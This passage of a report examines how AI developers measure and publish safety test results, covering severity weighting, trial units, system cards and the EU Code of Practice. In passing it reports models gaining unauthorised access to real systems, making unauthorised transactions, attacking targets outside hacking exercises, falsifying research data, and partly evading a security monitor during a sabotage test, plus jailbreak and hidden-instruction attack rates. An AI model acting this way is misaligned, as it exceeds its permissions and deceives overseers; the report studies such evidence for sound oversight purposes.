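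Employees are few and mostly trustworthy, so the main concern is what the model itself might do with the access they give it. According to The Next Web, Claude writes a large majority of the code that Anthropic adds to its products and systems. Anthropic notes that a model used widely inside an AI company could influence its successors' training and the evidence people use to judge their safety.

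Suppose staff at the invented company give the model 500,000 tasks a day, and one in 100,000 ends in a harmful action, for a total of five a day. Count a harmful reply to an ordinary user as one unit of harm. If each harmful action is 10,000 times as bad, because the model can change important code, the five add up to 50,000 units, compared with 990 from the 99 million ordinary public conversations. The severity weight is a guess, and the result is proportional to it, so a developer should treat this estimate more as a reason to limit the model's permissions than as a measurement.

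The marginal comparison is of little use here because a rival's model has no access to this company's systems. A worst-case test is more informative if the assessor treats the model as the attacker and asks what it could do with its permissions before someone stopped it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests. The models' usual cybersecurity safeguards were off, and an outside company had misconfigured the test environment, leaving the models connected to the internet. Anthropic blamed its own operational security, as well as the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm to complete a narrow task.

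Public release is therefore too late for the first risk assessment, as METR argues, and Anthropic's policy partly reflects this. The company must publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks of sabotage or runaway AI research than any model it has already publicly analysed. The model may already be in use during those 30 days.

Outsiders have little independent evidence about internal use. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, describe their review for METR as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. Reviewers who depend on a company's account can find weak arguments in it,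 but they can't discover an incident the company missed. A developer can switch off an internal model far more easily than recall published weights, but someone has to notice any sabotage first.

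## How should results under several framings be reported?

Outsiders can judge a release decision only if they know what each published figure measures. In September 2026, OpenAI published two results for GPT-6 Astra that both come to 8.5% but have very little in common. One is from tests that used requests for forbidden hacking help, written to get around the model's refusals. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of these requests, so it didn't refuse the other 8.5%.

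In the other test, attackers hid instructions in material that Astra read while doing a task for someone else. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems against attack, estimated the chance that at least one of 15 attempts at a scenario would succeed. OpenAI's system card reports an average of 8.5%. If every scenario were equally vulnerable and the attempts were independent, the chance of success per attempt would be about 0.6%. OpenAI could have published either number from the same test, but 0.6% would have made Astra seem much safer.

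### What system cards contain now

The Astra card has results for several kinds of use. The table compares five of its tests.

| Test | Use it represents | Unit | Form of the result | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disallowed content | Real conversations chosen for their difficulty | Reply, including any actions | Share handled safely | Off |
| Fixed jailbreaks | Attacks written by AI models | Attack | Refusal rate with a 95% interval | Off |
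| Adaptive jailbreaks | Attackers who adjust to each reply | All of an attacker's attempts | Success rate of the defence for each number of attempts | Off |
| Hidden instructions | 1,810 selected attacks | Scenario with up to 15 attempts | Estimated attack success rate | On |
| Coding agent's own misconduct | Replayed tasks from OpenAI staff | Task | 34 serious flags in 54,218 tasks | Usual product setup |

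OpenAI explains most of these choices clearly. It warns that the jailbreak results cover "one layer of robustness in our safety stack", because the filters that protect the public were off. In the adaptive test, the model passes only if it withstands every attempt, so readers can see how protection declines as an attacker keeps trying.

However, the rows differ in harm, unit and safeguards all at once. A reader can't follow one harm from ordinary use to determined attack, because the only row based on a broad sample of past work is about the agent's own misconduct. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.4 came closer by letting readers compare two rates for a single kind of content. One section covered difficult prompts, and another, which OpenAI called a pilot, estimated rates for a sample broadly representative of recent traffic.

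Safeguards can also change how much better a new model looks than an old one. In simulated office work, the older GPT-5.6 Sol made unauthorised transactions in 38.0% of the relevant tests and Astra in 6.8%, a more than fivefold difference. With OpenAI's default instructions about when to ask the user for confirmation, the rates fell to 7.4% and 4.3%, less than a twofold difference. OpenAI published both comparisons. Publishing only the first would have greatly exaggerated how much the upgrade mattered to users.

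Exact counts are less common than percentages. In nine public disclosures about advanced models, Kaur found only one result that gave the exact numbers of both harmful outcomes and trials, and none that reported how far the trials depended on each other.

The Astra card reports some results better by including the counts. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found that Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research task, and Sol in 36 of 100. From these counts, a reader can calculate 95% intervals of roughly 0.1% to 0.3% for Astra and 27% to 46% for Sol. Apollo tested Sol on far fewer runs, but the difference between the two rates is much too large for that to matter.

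Anthropic's cards also raise the question of which version of a model a result describes. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers two configurations of one model with different levels of safeguards, so a refusal rate for Fable does not show what a Mythos user can obtain. Anthropic's summary of its tests of Claude Opus 5 separates single harmful requests, harmless requests and longer conversations. But it describes the results in words, such as "high harmless response rates", which could mean 97% or 99.9%.

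A third style is to report only changes from an earlier model. Google's November 2025 model card for Gemini 3 Pro gave automated content-safety results as percentage changes from Gemini 2.5 Pro, without the underlying rates. Readers could therefore tell whether Google thought the model had improved, but not how often it failed.

The layout of a card can also make one harm hard to follow. The card for Claude 5.2, which Mowshowitz reviewed, has separate chapters on cybersecurity, on safeguards and harmlessness, and on agents. Someone who wants to know how the model could contribute to hacking may need results from all three.

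### What the EU Code requires

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* requires developers who sign it to write a Model Report before they put a model on the market. The report goes to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises such models. Under Measure 7.1, it must describe how people have used the model and how the developer expects them to use it. This includes use in developing, overseeing or evaluating other models, so a developer can't leave out use by its own staff.

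Under Measure 7.3, the developer must explain its "uncertainties and assumptions about how the model would be used" and built into other systems. It must also compare the risk with safeguards to the risk from the fully elicited model. For the invented service, attackers succeed in 30% of attempts with the safeguards and could succeed in every attempt without them. The comparison shows a regulator how much the developer relies on its safeguards, and what the success rate might become if someone stole the weights.

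Measure 7.2 links these assumptions to the release decision. The developer must justify its view that the risk is acceptable and describe the foreseeable conditions that would invalidate that justification. The invented company might write that its case depends on attacks staying below 0.05% of conversations. If attacks then rose to 0.1%, nobody could dismiss the change as unimportant. Under Measure 7.6, a material change in use is itself a reason to update the report.

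The Code is much less specific about numbers. These measures don't require a developer to give the share of each kind of use, or to say whether a rate counts replies or people, so a signatory could describe its expected users without a single percentage. The signatory must include all evaluation results relevant to understanding the risk, along with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Five samples are enough to show that a test consists of blunt requests in English, but too few to confirm a failure rate of 1%.

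The AI Office receives the report with only the redactions that national security law requires. Under Measure 10.2, the developer publishes just a summary, and only as far as this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. It can remove details that would weaken safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. Customers and researchers might therefore never learn what usage the developer assumed.

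### Kaur's template

Kaur proposes a form with 22 fields, which a developer would complete for each harm and each model before citing a clean red-team result as evidence of safety. Five of the fields do most of the work:

- **Exact counts.** The developer gives the number of harmful outcomes and the number of trials, both in the same unit.
- **Trial unit.** It says whether a trial is one prompt or one whole attack campaign.
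- **Upper bound.** It gives the highest harm rate that the result leaves plausible, with a separate bound that allows for similar prompts.
- **Positive control.** It reports how often the same test succeeds against a model known to have the dangerous ability.
- **Claim licensed.** It states the strongest conclusion that a test of this size and design can support.

Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build the reference models needed for a positive control but almost never report the results of testing them.

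The claim a developer may make depends on how rare the harm is. Finding no harm in 520 prompts supports a strong claim if the developer is worried about a 1% harm rate, but if the concern is one in 10,000, the developer may report only the upper bound on the harm rate. For harms too rare for any practical number of prompts to detect, Kaur wants the developer to say so on the form and name the other evidence it relies on.

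Claims that one model is safer than another need even more data. A developer needs about 3,679 prompts per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5%. With 520 prompts, the chance is 22.6%. System cards contain many comparisons between models, so this field might change them most.

The form was designed for single tests, so it has no fields for the share of real use that a test represents, the severity of the harm, or which safeguards were on. Combining results from several kinds of use requires all three.

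### How software security separates severity from likelihood

Security engineers faced a similar problem with flaws in ordinary software. They commonly rate a flaw from 0 to 10 with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), maintained by FIRST, an international association of security response teams. The base score describes the flaw itself, including how an attacker could reach it and how much damage could follow. Many organisations treated that score as the whole risk, even though it doesn't reflect whether anyone is exploiting the flaw or whether the organisation depends on the affected program.

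CVSS 4.0, which FIRST released in November 2023, attaches a label to each score to show what information went into it.

| Label | Information included |
|---|---|
| CVSS-B | The flaw itself |
| CVSS-BT | The flaw, and whether attackers have or use a way to exploit it |
| CVSS-BE | The flaw, and the organisation's own systems and defences |
| CVSS-BTE | All of these |

If nobody supplies information about attackers, the CVSS calculation assumes that they are already exploiting the flaw. A CVSS-B score is therefore cautious in that respect, and readers can tell this from the label.

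FIRST publishes a separate estimate of likelihood, the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS). Every day, it gives each publicly listed flaw a probability that attackers will try to exploit it in the next 30 days. EPSS doesn't measure the damage they would do. Suppose one flaw has a severity of 9.8 and a 0.1% chance of exploitation, while another has a severity of 7 and a 50% chance. A company that can fix only one this week should usually choose the second, unless the first is in something like a hospital's life-support equipment. The company needs both numbers to make that judgment, but it can't just multiply them, because a severity of 10 doesn't mean twice the damage of a 5.

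AI developers could easily copy the labels. "30%, attack campaigns, safeguards on" is only slightly longer than "30%" and much harder to misread. EPSS would be harder to copy because it learns from a long record of software flaws and attempts to exploit them. AI companies have no shared record of that size, and they don't notice every attack.

### A sample report

The invented service from earlier in the report could present its test results like this. Harmful outcomes are reported as counts, and the ranges are 95% intervals.

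| Class of use | Share of real use | One trial | Harmful outcomes | Rate | Safeguards | Severity weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99% | Conversation | 10 in 1,000,000 | 0.001% (0.0005–0.0018%) | On | 1 |
| Foreseeable misuse | 0.99% | Test conversation | 10 in 1,000 | 1% (0.5–1.8%) | On | 1 |
| Determined attack | 0.01% | Campaign | 3 in 10 | 30% (7–65%) | On | 100 |
| Determined attack | None at present | Campaign | 10 in 10 | 100% (69–100%) | Off | 100 |

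The last row provides the comparison in Measure 7.3. It has no share of real use because the company doesn't offer the model without safeguards, but it would apply if someone stole the weights.

A few sentences should accompany each row. For ordinary use, the company would say which conversations it sampled, when they took place and which users it left out. For misuse, it would list the kinds of misuse it tested, since the 1% doesn't cover any it failed to think of. For attacks, it would describe the attackers' skills, time and budget, and how they did against the positive control.

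The company can then state what each row supports. Probably fewer than two in 100,000 ordinary conversations will end in harm, as long as people keep using the service the same way. About one in 100 tested misuse cases ends in harm. Attackers of the stated kind can succeed, but ten campaigns are too few to show whether they succeed one time in 15 or two times in three.

### Why the rows need weights

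Any single number that combines the table's first three rows depends on how they are weighted. Adding them up gives 23 harmful outcomes in 1,001,010 trials, or 0.0023%, but that figure mostly reflects the company's decision to run a million ordinary trials and only ten campaigns. A simple average of the three rates gives about 10.3%, as if determined attacks made up a third of all use.

Weighting each class's rate by that class's share of real use gives an overall rate of about 0.014% for the service. The figure from the first shortcut is about six times too low, and the figure from the second is more than 700 times too high.

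The company can also use the weights to decide where to spend its next testing budget. With 10,000 attacks a day and a severity weight of 100, the interval of 7% to 65% means that attacks could cause about 67,000 to 650,000 units of harm a day. The range for misuse is only about 4,800 to 18,000, so another 20 campaigns would improve the estimate of total harm far more than another million ordinary conversations would.

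This calculation is valid only if a campaign in the test corresponds to an attack conversation in the logs. For the invented service, it counts each attack conversation as one complete campaign. If a typical campaign took 50 conversations instead, the 10,000 attack conversations would amount to 200 campaigns and about 60 successes a day. With the same test results, the harm from attacks would fall from 300,000 units to 6,000, and misuse, at 9,900 units, would become the company's biggest problem.

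### Replies, conversations and people

Even within one class of use, the same events can produce very different rates. Suppose 1,000 people each have ten conversations with a chatbot, each conversation has ten replies, and 100 of the 100,000 replies are harmful.

| Where the harmful replies occur | Rate per reply | Rate per conversation | Rate per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| One each in conversations with 100 different people | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
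| All in ten conversations with one person | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

The rate per reply is the same in both cases, but in the first the developer has a problem that affects many people once each, while in the second one person is in serious trouble or is deliberately producing harmful material.

OpenAI's tests of long conversations about mental health show how a published score depends on whether it counts messages or conversations. An AI model plays a difficult user, and OpenAI reports the share of the tested model's messages that comply with OpenAI's policies. If the tested model sent 20 messages in every conversation and exactly one violated the policies, it would score 95%, but the share of conversations without a violation would be zero.

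The right unit depends on the decision. An engineer who wants to know how often a filter will have to act needs the rate per reply. A parent deciding whether to let a teenager use the service would learn more from the rate per user. Rates per user also need a period. If 0.1% of users have a harmful conversation each week, the share over a year could be 0.1% if they are always the same people, or about 5% if the risk is independent each week. For harms to third parties, these units may not be enough. A Grok user who made fake nude images of 50 classmates would count once in a rate per user, despite harming 50 people.

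Developers can avoid much of this confusion by publishing counts in at least two units. They should also say when they change the set of trials. Suppose a model fails 50 of 1,000 prompts, and the developer then drops 600 prompts that every recent model passes. The failure rate rises from 5% to 12.5% with no change in the model. OpenAI warns that scores in different system cards are generally not comparable, because its policies, graders and datasets change. For important harms, a developer could make scores comparable by running the old test alongside the new one for at least one release.

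### Forecasts that can be wrong

A developer that calls a risk "low" can rarely be proved wrong. If it forecasts that graders will flag between 0.0005% and 0.003% of ordinary conversations in the first 30 days, anyone with access to the results can check the forecast. The forecasts OpenAI has published since GPT-5.4 are a good start, although some have been far off and it didn't finish comparing them with the results for GPT-5.5.

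To make a forecast checkable, the developer has to fix the definition of harm, the grader, the unit, the users covered and the period in advance. For the Astra card, OpenAI increased the categories of misconduct it tracks in coding tasks from 6 to 11. A broader list can produce more flags even when the model behaves the same, so the developer needs to keep the old grader running until it has checked the old forecast.

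The range should be wider than the statistical interval in the sample report. That interval covers only the chance variation in which conversations the company sampled, and forecasts also go wrong because the simulation differs from the real product. The company can check whether its ranges are the right width by comparing its forecasts with the actual rates. If it makes 20 forecasts and gives each range a 90% chance of containing the actual rate, about 18 of the ranges should contain it. If only 12 do, the ranges are too narrow and readers should widen the next ones.

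OpenAI's change log for the Astra card would be a good place to publish the outcomes. It already contains dated corrections, including one for health scores that were wrong because a test was misconfigured. The original forecasts should stay visible beside the outcomes, or a company could quietly replace the ones that proved wrong.

Forecasts about attackers need a different form, because a developer can't replay attacks that nobody has tried yet. The developer could follow EPSS and estimate the chance that an outsider will report a reliable way past its biology safeguards within 30 days of release. One such forecast can't show whether the developer's estimates are accurate, since an event with a 20% chance may well happen. If several companies pooled their forecasts over a few years, they could find out. They would have to pay outsiders for reports of bypasses and publish how many they received,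 since a company that discouraged reports would otherwise appear to have forecast well.

### Would fuller reports help attackers?

Some results are dangerous to publish in detail. If the invented company announced that attacks succeeded 5% of the time in its chat app and 40% in its coding tool, it would direct attackers to the coding tool, and describing the methods that worked would be even more dangerous.

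Most of what readers need is less sensitive. Skilled attackers would already have assumed that success was possible, so they will hardly be surprised that three of ten skilled teams succeeded. The company can publish the overall rate and the attackers' budget, give the AI Office the breakdown by product, and release more once it has fixed the weakness. It can't take that last step for a model with public weights, because people will go on using the vulnerable version, so more of that model's report may have to remain confidential.

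OpenAI has published unflattering results in roughly this way. It told Astra to sabotage simulated versions of the company's own systems and hide what it was doing. Astra had some success in keeping OpenAI's monitoring system from rating the incident high enough in priority to alert the security team. OpenAI disclosed this with a shortened, redacted example, so outsiders learned that the monitoring was imperfect without getting full instructions for evading it.

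### Would more numbers be easier to misuse?

The Astra card contains plenty of accurate figures that could be quoted selectively. An advertiser could quote 99.99%, Astra's score for following its developer's instructions when a user tries to override them. A critic could quote the UK AI Security Institute, which put Astra in simulated hacking exercises and found that it attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs, or 12%. OpenAI could reply that this happened in only 2 of 500 runs when the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly.

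A company that publishes only one figure has chosen which result readers see, and nobody else can see what it left out. With the full table, a critic or journalist can at least supply a row that someone else left out when quoting it. Labeling each figure with its test conditions also helps, because someone who quotes "12%, simulated hacking exercises, internet access not mentioned" has already given readers most of the context.

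A developer can also report its own results selectively. If it tests 20 harms on two equally safe models, one of the 20 comparisons will probably look like a significant improvement by chance. It should therefore decide before testing which rows it will publish, and keep the same rows from one release to the next. Some people will still quote the most convenient number, whatever the format.

### Can usage shares stay confidential?

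Companies have legitimate reasons not to publish their traffic data. Competitors could learn which products are growing, and a very small category might expose individuals. If a report said that three users in one country had shown signs of psychosis, someone might identify them.

A usage distribution consists of shares, though, and shares reveal much less than volumes. OpenAI has already published the share of users with signs of suicidal planning, and Anthropic has published the share of conversations that broke its election rules. A company can merge its smallest categories to protect users' privacy. The AI Act's confidentiality rules also cover the information that signatories send to the AI Office under the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*.

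Publishing ranges instead of exact shares is a reasonable compromise for some purposes. Suppose the invented company says only that attacks make up between 0.001% and 0.1% of conversations. Readers could calculate that the overall harm rate is between about 0.011% and 0.041%, a fourfold range. But the harm weighted by severity could be from about 41,000 to 3 million units a day. Readers couldn't tell from a range that wide whether the service had a serious problem, so a regulator or an independent auditor would need to see the exact share and confirm the company's total.
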